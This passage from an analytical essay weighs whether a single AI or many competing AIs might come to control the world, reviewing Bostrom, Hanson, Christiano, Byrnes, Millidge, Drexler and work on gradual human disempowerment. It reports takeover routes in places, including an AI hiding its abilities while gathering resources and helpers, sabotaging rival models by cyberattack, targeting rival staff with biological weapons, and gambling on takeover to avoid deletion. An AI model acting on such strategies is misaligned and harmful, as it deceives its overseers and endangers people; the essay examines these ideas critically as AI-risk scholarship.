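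That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people. Karnofsky expects the number to grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing.

Both of his inputs are rough. He took them from Ajeya Cotra's report on how much computing a transformative AI might need, but did not use its central estimates. He assumes that running the AI takes about a tenth of the computing in the report's central estimate, and that training it takes about ten times the computing the report expected to be available in 2036.

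Amodei gives more recent figures for a similar calculation. He writes that the computers used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, which he says matches the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027. At his range of 10 to 100 times human speed, one million copies, the low end, would do 10 million to 100 million years of human-speed thinking in one year. Copies can also work continuously. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes about 2,000, so each year of continuous thinking equals about 4.4 years of full-time work.

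| | Karnofsky, 2022 | Amodei's figures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10³⁰ operations to train, 10¹⁴ per second to run one copy | 1 million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Years of human-speed thinking in one year | 300 million | 10 to 100 million |
| The same in full-time workers (× 4.4) | 1.3 billion | 44 to 440 million |
| Share of 5 billion people of working age | 26% | 1% to 9% |

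The newer figures give a smaller workforce, though even the low end is larger than the working population of most countries. Both calculations assume that a copy is as good as a person at every task, never has to wait and always has useful work to do. They also assume that the developer still has the computers after training, which may not be true if it rented them and has spent its budget.

The first calculation is also very sensitive to its inputs. If the AI needed 100 times as much computing to run, perhaps because it had to reason at length before each action, 300 million copies would become 3 million. If training took 10²⁶ operations instead of 10³⁰, the same division would give about 30,000 copies. This second result is slightly odd, since an AI that takes less computing to train should, if anything, be more worrying. The number of computers an AI could get hold of is probably a better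 guide to how many copies could run than the number that trained it.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky on the EA Forum, doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, or that they would be useful outside certain kinds of knowledge work. It still finds his conclusion plausible, even without such large numbers. More important here, his argument also requires the AIs to coordinate against people, so it supports takeover by one AI only if the copies act as one.

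### From the first general AI to world control

The argument has five steps. The first general AI speeds up AI research, which widens its lead until it has a decisive strategic advantage. It then stops its rivals and makes its control permanent. Proponents argue for some of these steps much more fully than for others.

People who think one AI could take control have a good argument that general AI would speed up AI research. This research consists largely of programming, mathematics and designing experiments, and a general AI can by definition do nearly all of this work. Many copies of it could also work at once. The size of the speedup is less clear, because experiments use scarce chips.

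Bostrom also argues that the leader's advantage would widen, and gives an example. Suppose a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to an AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach superintelligence. If its nearest rival follows the same path six months behind, the leader will have a superintelligence three months before the rival's AI is doing most of its own improvement. The lead widens because the leader reaches the fast part first. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* applies a recent version of this argument to the United States and China.

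The example assumes that the leader keeps its discoveries to itself. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) adds that most of the improvement in the early stage comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that it is also improving quickly.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a different case for a large and sudden lead in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He believes that today's language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that human brains have and researchers have yet to discover. He guesses that once someone finds it, going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of work. He thinks a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system. The first such AI could then overtake everyone before anyone else noticed the method, even without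 improving itself.

This would make takeover by one AI much more likely, but it depends on a discovery that nobody has made. Byrnes also expects that language models will never reach superintelligence, and he says he does not argue for that belief in the essay. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote it, so his premise looks less plausible now.

The step from a lead to a decisive strategic advantage has less support. Bostrom says a project controlling the first superintelligence would probably have such an advantage, and he outlines how the AI might use it. The AI would hide its abilities while it gained money, computing power and human helpers, and act openly only once nobody could stop it. It might persuade people, break into computer systems or invent new technology. He thinks one cooperative person would be enough for it to begin acting in the physical world.

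He offers these routes as illustrations, and says that a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any person could. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test, because if a critic shows that one route would fail, a supporter can say the AI would choose another. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in Grace's discussion that very fast changes in ability would give a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such speed, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. He also thought a company that became very rich through AI was more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's.

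An AI with a decisive advantage could, by definition, stop its rivals, but whether it would is less obvious. Benjamin Ross Hoffman argues in *Paths to singleton* that strong agents today do not take everything from weaker ones because conquest uses a lot of resources, and because the most valuable thing a weaker party has is often its own people, who are worth less to a conqueror than to themselves. An AI much stronger than each of its rivals could conquer them using few resources and run copies of itself on their computers, so it would gain much more from seizing another agent's resources than people do. But this reasoning assumes that the AI wants as many resources as it can get.

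The permanence of a singleton is mostly an assumption. Hoffman treats one as almost certain to be stable once it exists, because it would be able and motivated to suppress any challenger. Bostrom adds that an AI could protect its values by checking every copy for errors. Such checks would guard against accidental changes, but they would do less to prevent disputes among copies that had learned different things, or to stop an AI from changing its values on purpose.

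A chain of plausible steps can still have an unlikely conclusion. If each of the five steps had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, and a supporter could reply that the steps have common causes. A very fast takeoff, for example, would make all three middle steps more likely.

### Why an AI might use an advantage that a state would not

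The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to preserve that monopoly, but the government never tried this. In 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected the proposal. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI in a comparable position would be less likely to hold back.

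One weakness of the comparison is that the United States may not have had a decisive advantage. It had only about nine atomic bombs in 1946. One participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have stopped it. If so, we can learn little from American restraint about what states do when they have a decisive advantage.

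Bostrom's first reason is that people and states are averse to risk, while an AI need not be. Few people would bet everything they own on a double-or-nothing coin toss, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of becoming ten times as large. Suppose an AI expects to have 1% of the world's resources if it does nothing, all of them if it tries to take over and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will try whenever its chance of success is above 1%. If it values them by their square root, so that each addition matters less than the last, it will try only when that chance is above 10%.

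But AIs might well pick up human caution, because they learn from human writing and from human judgements of their behaviour. Even a cautious AI might gamble if it expected its developer to delete it, since it would have nothing to lose. Bostrom adds that people often avoid drastic and irreversible acts because they are unsure of the outcome, and that a superintelligence might be better at predicting what would happen. Better predictions could also deter the AI if the plan was a bad one.

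His second reason is internal dissent. He imagines 100 conspirators of whom 60 could seize power and shut out the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could shut out the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could do the same to the other 15. Anyone who joins the first coup may be a victim of the next, so all of them have a reason to leave the existing rules alone. A single unified agent doesn't face this risk. This is a good argument if the AI is one agent, which is uncertain if it runs as a million copies. Part of the problem would also return if the AI depended on human helpers, because they would have to wonder what it would do with them afterwards.

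The third reason is that some people refuse to do certain things however good the results would be, and many act according to a role rather than trying to maximize anything. An AI might have no such restraint. Developers try to train it into their systems, and Bostrom's argument shows only that high intelligence would not supply it by itself, not that the training must fail. But developers would find it hard to learn in advance whether the training had worked, because an AI that cannot take over has little opportunity to show what it would do if it could.

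Moral restraint also depends on how much harm a takeover would do. World conquest in the 1940s would have meant killing millions of people. Bostrom asks his readers to imagine a country so advanced that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, or could persuade their populations to accept a fair world government. He doubts that there would be a convincing moral objection to using persuasion in this way. But if overwhelming technology makes a takeover easy and bloodless, governments will be tempted too, and the people who control an AI might abandon restraint before the AI does.

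### Whether taking over needs a civilisation

Building a power station or a chip factory takes a civilisation, with millions of specialists and centuries of accumulated knowledge. No person could do it alone, however intelligent. A common objection to takeover by one AI is that the AI would also need something like a civilisation, and that people would notice it long before it was complete.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, part of the online supplement to their book. Raising and training a new person takes decades, but once an AI has a skill, its developer can copy the trained AI onto as many computers as the developer has. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's model GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. They compare this to a small nation, but put little weight on the comparison because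 they doubt that one copy of an AI will ever be very similar to one person. They argue that if an AI is clever enough to take over with a million copies, there will probably be a million copies soon afterwards.

They also argue that an AI could start with what people have already built. It could run on existing computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories, and rely on human industry until it no longer needed to. Humans built a technological civilisation after starting with no tools at all, so a superintelligence that began with modern industry would have a much easier task.

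This is a convincing answer to the idea that an AI must first build a civilisation of its own. But an AI that relies on human industry also relies on the people who run that industry. If it harmed them too early, its electricity would fail. It would have to stay on good terms with people, or at least keep them from noticing anything, for as long as it took to replace them. Byrnes thinks this period could be very short, especially if the world already has enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. He also describes a slower path in which people keep building chips and robots for decades before an AI can do without them. That would give people far more time to notice and respond, and rival AIs more time to appear.

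### Intelligence and power among people

The most powerful people are seldom the most intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concluded that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

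If intelligence means something closer to skill at reasoning, it is only loosely related to power. Trump and Xi Jinping are powerful because their offices give them authority over other people, and being good at mathematics does not give anyone that authority. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* expresses doubt that any individual in history has gone from ordinary standing to control of everything as fast as takeover stories require, but says that a sufficiently superior AI could.

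Grace quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who makes a similar point about species. Bostrom says that a small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power, but Davis answers that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. Bostrom also expects the relationship between a superintelligence and people to be like that between people and mice. Davis asks what would happen if it were more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

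Yudkowsky usually replies that people differ very little from one another compared with how far an AI might exceed them all. Luck, birth and ambition can easily outweigh small differences in intelligence among people, but they might not outweigh a much larger difference. No chimpanzee has gained power over humans through luck or ambition. Henrich's argument that human power comes mainly from accumulated culture challenges this reply. Grace raises the same doubt when she asks why Bostrom credits general intelligence, when the evidence points at least as strongly to better ways of storing and passing on knowledge. This doubt does not rule out takeover, since an AI might well have both advantages, but it does mean that the human example cannot show what intelligence could achieve by itself.

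Ability may also spread more evenly across fields in an AI than in a person. A brilliant physicist is often a poor politician, partly because each field takes years to learn. Byrnes observes that all 8 billion people have basically the same brain design, which has learned farming, science and rocketry without modification. Copies of a single future AI design could learn every field at the same time and share what they learned. The AI could then combine a scientist's knowledge with a politician's skills, which few people do.

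Current systems give this reply only limited support. GPT-6 Astra is far broader than any human expert, but it did much better on very hard mathematics than on working at a command line. Persuasion and political judgement may be even harder to train, because an AI can check a proof at once but may wait years to learn whether a political decision was wise. An AI that was superb at research but mediocre at politics would find it hard to take over directly. It could, however, use its research skills to build a successor without that weakness, if no rival caught up first.

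## The case that many AIs would compete

### Many small advances

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Their blog posts fill much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from small advances that soon spread, so a single project is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world.

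Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It uses each generation of tools to build the next and keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people make better tools, but he thinks bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

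The nearest thing to a real UberTool was the team led by Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for thinking. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team was years ahead, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. A secretive project can read what others publish, but only its own staff can find the faults in its tools.

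Yudkowsky replied that much depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. Engelbart's mouse may have made his engineers a little faster, but they still had to do the inventing. A general AI could do the engineers' work itself. This difference makes Engelbart's failure weak evidence about AI. Hanson answered that he did not see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with good tools do.

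Hanson also listed 15 things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be wide if resources are unequal, if one win makes the next more likely, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be narrow if competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or need each other's products. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but no single group kept farming or industry to itself. He thinks the outcomes differed mainly because information leaked much more easily by the time farming and industry arose.

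Hanson writes that as the number of competitors grows, the best one beats the average by more but the second best by less. If quality follows a bell curve, the better of two competitors leads by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the best of 10 leads the runner-up by about 0.54, and the best of 100 by about 0.36. But if extreme results are common enough, extra competitors do not narrow the gap and may widen it.

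So it matters whether AI improves through many small steps or a few large ones. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds one big innovation in AI software. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he might change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system, or evidence of important design differences between human brains and those of other primates.

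The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, comes fairly close to such an innovation. But Google researchers published it in 2017, and OpenAI and other rivals built their own models on it. Hanson was arguably wrong about how large a single advance could be, but right that it would spread. AI companies now publish much less about their methods, so the next advance of that size may spread more slowly.

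### Gradual improvement and AI services

Paul Christiano's main argument for a gradual takeoff, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), is that many people will have built slightly worse AIs before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one. By then, he argues, the weaker AIs will have changed the economy, research and war, so the strongest AI will arrive in a world full of others almost as good.

Christiano argues that because many people are trying to make AI useful, somebody will probably have already made any small change that would make a system far more useful. One objection is that humans became far more powerful than chimpanzees after fairly small changes to the brain. Christiano replies that evolution left easy improvements unmade because it was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers select for useful abilities directly.

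He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. So even his slow takeoff would be much faster than anything in economic history.

In Grace's discussion of Bostrom's book, Christiano described how a sudden winner might appear if the importance of different resources changed abruptly. A company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90% if AI research ability suddenly became worth more than almost everything else. He thought this fairly unlikely, and less likely still if people saw it coming.

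Christiano's recent views make the case for a gradual takeoff less reassuring. In November 2026, he told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). If that happened and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would not have been slow by his own definition. A six-month lead would also cover half of the remaining path to superintelligence.

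However, he also thinks there is a good chance that the most powerful systems, or the techniques behind them, would be stolen or leaked. Theft, an extreme case of the leaks on Hanson's list, could produce a rival almost overnight, though the thief would still need enough computers to run what it had stolen.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questions whether advanced AI would come as a single agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of AI services, each delivering a particular result with limited resources and time. One might translate a document and another design a chip. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* points out that creating a new service is a task that services can perform. AI could therefore speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself, and the services together could do everything a superintelligence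 could.

Drexler argues that people can have superhuman help with a task without giving any system a lasting goal of its own. A superhuman translator, for example, does not need plans for the world. If someone later built an agent with such plans, other people would already have AI services of similar ability that they could use to resist it.

The AI industry's main products, however, are single, very general models, and companies plan, test and advertise their work accordingly, as Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) observe in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*. People can still use a general model as a service by giving it one limited task at a time. But many customers want an agent that will pursue a goal for days without supervision, and they may pay more for it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* itself warns that AI moves closer to a singleton as it becomes both more general and better able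 to act on the world. It suggests that funding specialised research tools may help prevent this.

### Whether one AI could replace a research community

Hanson's thousands of small insights might not have to come from thousands of people. A developer running a million copies of one AI would have a large research community and could keep every discovery secret. Singer and Garzino Demo, philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, give a reason to doubt that this community would do research as well as a more varied one. Copies of the same model share blind spots, so they tend to get stuck in the same places.

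The case relies partly on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page (2004). In its model, a problem has many possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one is best. A problem solver starts from some solution and improves it until it gets stuck. In a group, each member starts where the others got stuck. The theorem assumes that no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point, and that for any solution short of the best, some solver can improve on it. Under these assumptions, a large enough group picked at random from a large enough pool of solvers will outperform an equally large group of the pool's best individual solvers.

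The proof works because the best individuals in a very large pool are nearly all alike, so they get stuck at the same solutions. A large random group does better because it almost certainly contains somebody who can improve on any solution where the others are stuck. A million copies of the best AI would be an extreme case of the group whose members are too similar.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objected that this result follows almost trivially from its assumptions. Singer and colleagues later found in simulations that it also depends on the kind of problem. Random groups do well when similar solutions have unrelated values, because past success is then a poor guide, but groups of experts can do better when similar solutions have similar values.

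Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010) modeled how closely researchers should be connected. Each simulated researcher uses whichever of two methods looks better so far and shares the results with certain others. If everyone sees everyone else's results, the group agrees sooner but is more often wrong, because a few misleading early results can make everyone abandon the better method. Singer and Garzino Demo illustrate this with stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and research on that idea nearly stopped. A few dissenters kept pursuing it, and in the 1980s it turned out to be right.

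Bostrom's billion copies, which merge their databases every hour, would be as closely connected as researchers can be, so they might spread a mistake as efficiently as a discovery. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) found that Zollman's effect appears mainly when the problem is hard, for instance when the two methods are almost equally good. An AI could also keep some of its copies apart on purpose.

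These results are about discovery. They do not show that power would be divided, because one owner could run the whole team. Singer and Garzino Demo describe ways to make agents differ using only one underlying model, such as giving them different instructions or making their outputs more random. They think models with different designs or training data would differ more deeply, but one company could train those as well. The results also do not compare a group with a single mind far better than any of the group's members. Hong and Page exclude that case by assuming that no solver always finds the best solution.

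The results give some support to Hanson. An AI with uniform copies would probably miss things that a varied outside world discovers, which would make it harder to pull ahead in every field at once. It could make its copies more varied to avoid this, but then they might be harder to keep united, especially if it gave them partly conflicting objectives, as Singer and Garzino Demo recommend.

### Competition in the AI market

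Companies might also keep one another in check. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and investor who spent 13 years at Microsoft, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that the most advanced AI is not a natural monopoly. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could, as with a city's water pipes.

Naam compares language models with operating systems. People chose Windows because it had the most programs, and programmers wrote for Windows because it had the most users. Language models have no such lock-in, because a person can take the same question to a rival model with almost no effort. Naam thinks competition between several companies that keep their weights private already makes monopoly much less likely. Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, reduce the danger further.

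This is a good account of the market for chatbots, but some forces can limit competition. An advanced model is expensive to train but cheap to provide to one more customer, which often favours large firms. Customers may also find it harder to switch to a rival once an AI has spent years learning how they work.

A more serious problem is that an AI company need not sell its best system. UberTool planned to keep its main improvements for itself until it was ready to dominate everyone. A company could do the same with an AI that is good at AI research, and customers' ability to switch between the weaker models on sale would not stop it. Open-weight models would help only if they stayed capable enough to resist the hidden system.

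Market power is also very different from world control. In the late 1990s, Microsoft supplied the operating system for more than 90% of personal computers, but the US government could still take it to court. If one AI company gained a monopoly, it would still have to obey governments, unless its AI made it strong enough to refuse. Naam's argument therefore makes one path to single rule less likely, namely the path through commercial dominance. (His main concern is which world would be safer, and he favours many AIs in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* as well.)

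### Objections to Bostrom's arguments

Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), disputes the case for a single winner more directly. Wu answers four arguments for that case, taken mainly from Bostrom, and offers three in favour of many AIs. Wu claims only that competition among AIs is a "non-negligible possibility". The objections are strong enough to support that claim, but they do not show that competition is more likely than a single winner.

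Bostrom argues that an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would probably use it. Wu answers that an AI with several goals may want to spend its resources on other things, and that it may never gain the advantage. Wu's point about motive is reasonable and resembles Thorstad's. But an AI that chose not to use a decisive advantage would still have no equals, so its restraint would not create a balance of power.

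Bostrom also expects an AI to grow without the waste and disloyalty that trouble large organisations. Wu concedes this too readily, writing that the parts of an AI will never betray it. The objection is that even a superintelligence may lack a decisive advantage, because a slightly weaker rival might be able to resist it and other rivals might be working in secret. The first point is sound, since an advantage depends on what others have. Secret rivals are less plausible if the strongest AIs need enormous data centres.

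Wu has a better answer to the claim that a leader could keep its methods secret and that rivals would need too long to copy them. Rivals can make their own discoveries instead. If progress gets harder at higher levels of ability, the leader will slow down first and the others will close the gap. This is a good answer if progress does get harder, but Wu gives little evidence that it will.

The remaining argument is that a breakthrough could give one AI the kind of advantage that ships and guns gave European conquerors. Wu replies that chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb exploded only in July 1945, and even then the United States did not control the world. During such a delay, others who know the same science can prepare to resist, and resisting usually takes less time than conquering.

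The example is weaker than it looks. Physicists everywhere knew about fission, yet no rival had a bomb until 1949. An AI might also turn a discovery into a weapon in far less than the seven years the bomb took. Defence can also be harder than attack. Stopping a nuclear missile is much harder than building one, so states have relied on the threat of retaliation, which requires weapons that can survive the first attack.

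Wu's arguments for many AIs vary in strength. One is that physical limits would slow an AI down and give its rivals time. Wu estimates that the 2016 version of AlphaGo, an AI that plays the board game Go, used about 164,000 watts when running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly one eight-thousandth as much. But these limits would slow the rivals too. If every stage of development takes twice as long for everyone, the leader's head start in months also doubles.

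Another argument is that if general AI depends on a few simple principles, small teams and even individuals could build their own, and there would soon be too many AIs for one to suppress. Byrnes starts from a similar premise but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Which outcome is more likely depends on whether the method would spread before the first AI became too strong to challenge.

Wu also suggests that AIs may end up with similar abilities because training repeatedly rewards the goal of survival. This is the weakest of the three arguments because AIs could share that goal and still differ in ability, just as two countries can be equally determined to survive but very unequal in strength.

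### A few AIs or very many

In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two kinds of world with many AIs. In an oligopoly, a few AIs compete in a fairly stable balance. In what he calls a fully diluted world, so many AIs exist that they form a market economy or multiply until they reach the limits of available energy. He sees these as two ends of a scale. Game theory suits the oligopoly, because each AI has to anticipate what the others will do, while economics and evolutionary theory are more useful for the fully diluted world.

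An oligopoly of AIs is closer to single rule than a world of many AIs is. With three AIs, a merger between two might end the balance. With millions, each AI would be easier to defeat, but an aspiring ruler would have to deal with a great many before they could organise. Most current arguments about rival AI companies and countries are about an oligopoly, even when they are presented as being about a world of many AIs.

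Millidge also argues that an AI seeking to rule alone would need a good head start and self-improvement without steeply diminishing returns. Each doubling of its ability would have to take much less time than its rivals needed to catch up. It would then have to turn its intelligence into power before they reached the same level.

He thinks a cyberattack would be the quickest way to do this. An AI that broke into a rival company's computers could delete the rival's model, or introduce small errors into its training that nobody would notice. He thinks defenders usually have the advantage, and they would have good AIs of their own, but he suspects a superintelligence would be very good at attacking. A biological weapon aimed at the staff of rival projects might take weeks or months to prepare, and the attacker would have to work in secret while the defenders could look for a cure openly. An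 AI might also mislead its rivals with convincing but false research papers.

Slower methods are less likely to work in a close race. Elections are years apart, and Millidge doubts that an AI could earn enough within a few months to buy up the computers and researchers its rivals need. He concludes that the conditions for a single ruler are demanding and probably will not hold, but he thinks confidence either way would be foolhardy.

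He also points out that better computer security and other measures against a harmful AI would stop a well-intentioned one from disabling its harmful rivals. Safety work may therefore make a world of many AIs more likely.

### Why balances of power persist

Hanson asked Yudkowsky during their debate why an unfriendly AI would go to war instead of using its discoveries to trade. People and states have usually had good reasons to let their rivals survive, even weaker ones. Most of these reasons depend on the stronger side needing something the weaker side has.

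Hanson lists specialisation as one way competitors can all survive, with each adapting to a different niche. No country today makes everything it needs to build advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns, and those machines contain parts from hundreds of other firms. A country that ruined its suppliers would soon run out of chips.

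But specialisation lasts only while it is hard to learn someone else's trade, and copies of one AI with enough robots might eventually replace every supplier. Physical work would probably take the longest to take over, so specialisation and the balance it provides should fade slowly.

Gains from trade are more general, because they exist even when one side is better at everything. In David Ricardo's example from 1817, Portugal needs the labour of 80 people for a year to make a unit of wine and 90 to make a unit of cloth, while England needs 120 and 100. Portugal is better at both, but a unit of cloth takes as much labour as 1.125 units of wine there and only 0.83 in England. If England trades a unit of cloth for a unit of wine, both countries gain.

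AI might increase these gains. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests that AI assistants could make it much cheaper to find trading partners, agree on terms and enforce contracts. AIs that can read each other's code could check in advance whether a partner would keep its word, which people cannot do.

Ricardo's argument shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking over. Suppose a weaker AI owns a data centre, and trade with it is worth 2 units a year to a stronger AI. If the stronger AI could seize the data centre and produce 30 units a year with its own copies, it would gain from attacking unless it lost a great deal in the attack. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after people had tractors, but that work no longer covered the cost of their feed and land. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million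 around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* makes a similar point with formal models of conflict between people and AIs whose goals differ. By default, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by permanently disempowering the other, whatever the other does, even though conflict harms both sides and both would prefer peace. The same reasoning could apply to two AIs. Players who meet repeatedly can often escape such a dilemma, because each can punish the other's bad behaviour later. But a side that has permanently lost its power cannot punish anyone, so the prospect of future trade is weak protection against a single decisive attack.

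As Hoffman argues, conquest has usually been expensive. Nuclear weapons have increased what an attacker can lose, so a country that can destroy a few of its attacker's cities may be safe even if it would certainly lose the war.

Automation could reduce many of these obstacles to conquest, because an attacker would need neither the skills of the people it conquered nor the loyalty of human troops. *Liberty by Design* warns that a commander with fully automated armed forces could seize power. Nuclear retaliation would remain a danger unless the attacker could find or disable the weapons first.

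Weaker AIs could unite against the strongest one even if it did not need any of them. Suppose one AI has 30% of the world's power and seven others have 10% each. The leader could defeat any one of them, but any four together would be stronger. Millidge compares this to strategy games such as *Civilization*. A player who gets ahead of computer opponents usually keeps growing until nobody can resist. Human opponents anticipate this and join forces against the leader, and long games often settle into two nearly equal blocs. He thinks AIs would behave more like these human players than most historical states did, because AIs could communicate instantly and would understand the danger.

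Coalitions of this kind defeated Napoleon, but they have often failed. In the third century BC, seven large states competed for control of China. Several formed alliances against Qin, the strongest, but the alliances kept breaking up, partly because Qin bribed officials and made separate deals. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin conquered the other six one by one. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth et al., 2007) examined eight international systems outside modern Europe over more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance.

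A coalition also has to act in time. If the AI with 30% doubled its power every six months and the others doubled theirs every year, it would be stronger than the other seven combined after about 15 months. They would have to notice the danger, agree that it was serious and attack before then, and each would be tempted to leave the fighting to the others.

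## Control by many AIs together, or by people through AI

Even if the weaker AIs united in time to stop the strongest one, people might still lose control of the world. A balance of power among AIs would protect the AIs but might not protect anyone else. Humans dominate other species even though no single person rules all of humanity. Human states have checked each other's ambitions for centuries, but this has not made life safer for the animals that people hunt or farm.

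Considering only one ruling AI or many rival AIs may therefore leave out the most likely outcomes. AIs could together displace people without any single AI ruling, or a person or small group could rule through obedient AIs.

### How people could lose power gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI planning to take it. They observe that economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

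The clearest case is the economy, where people do most of the producing and most of the buying. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and workers' pay has made up about 60% of output for over a century. People can buy things because others pay them for useful work. If AIs did that work, the pay would stop, and most people would lose their influence over what companies make.

Each company would have good reasons to make this change on its own. An AI is easy to copy, can work without rest, and is exempt from most of the taxes and rules that apply to employing a person. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to companies that didn't.

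People might get little warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse shortly before it is complete. Meanwhile, workers and employers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make people even less able to compete.

Governments have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to the people they ruled. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue, as a sign of what happens when the need weakens. These states need little tax from ordinary citizens and can use their wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might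 behave similarly. It could also automate its police and army, which no oil state has been able to do.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful ideas have always needed human followers, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. If AIs can create ideas and pass them on to each other, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily be led to play the same character. That ease helped it spread, though it did little harm.

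Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live very well but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they may be unable to meet their basic needs.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People are richer than today, but AIs make most decisions and command a growing share of resources | AIs outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people cannot afford necessities |
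| Culture | Human art flourishes, but AIs produce and select most of what people see | Culture develops mainly among AIs, or manipulates people for purposes they don't understand |
| Government | Elections continue and services improve, but politicians rely on advice that few people can check | The state treats people as a nuisance or a threat and can stop any protest before it starts |

### Whether people would stop it

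One objection is that each of these systems could correct the others. For example, a government could tax AI companies and share the money among its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people dependent on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. Companies can also influence the systems that are meant to correct them. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to sway governments and public attitudes.

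This reply shows only that the usual checks could fail. Norway has large oil reserves and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, perhaps because it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Many states pay generous pensions to people who no longer work. Neither example is a full test, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves. But both suggest that institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them.

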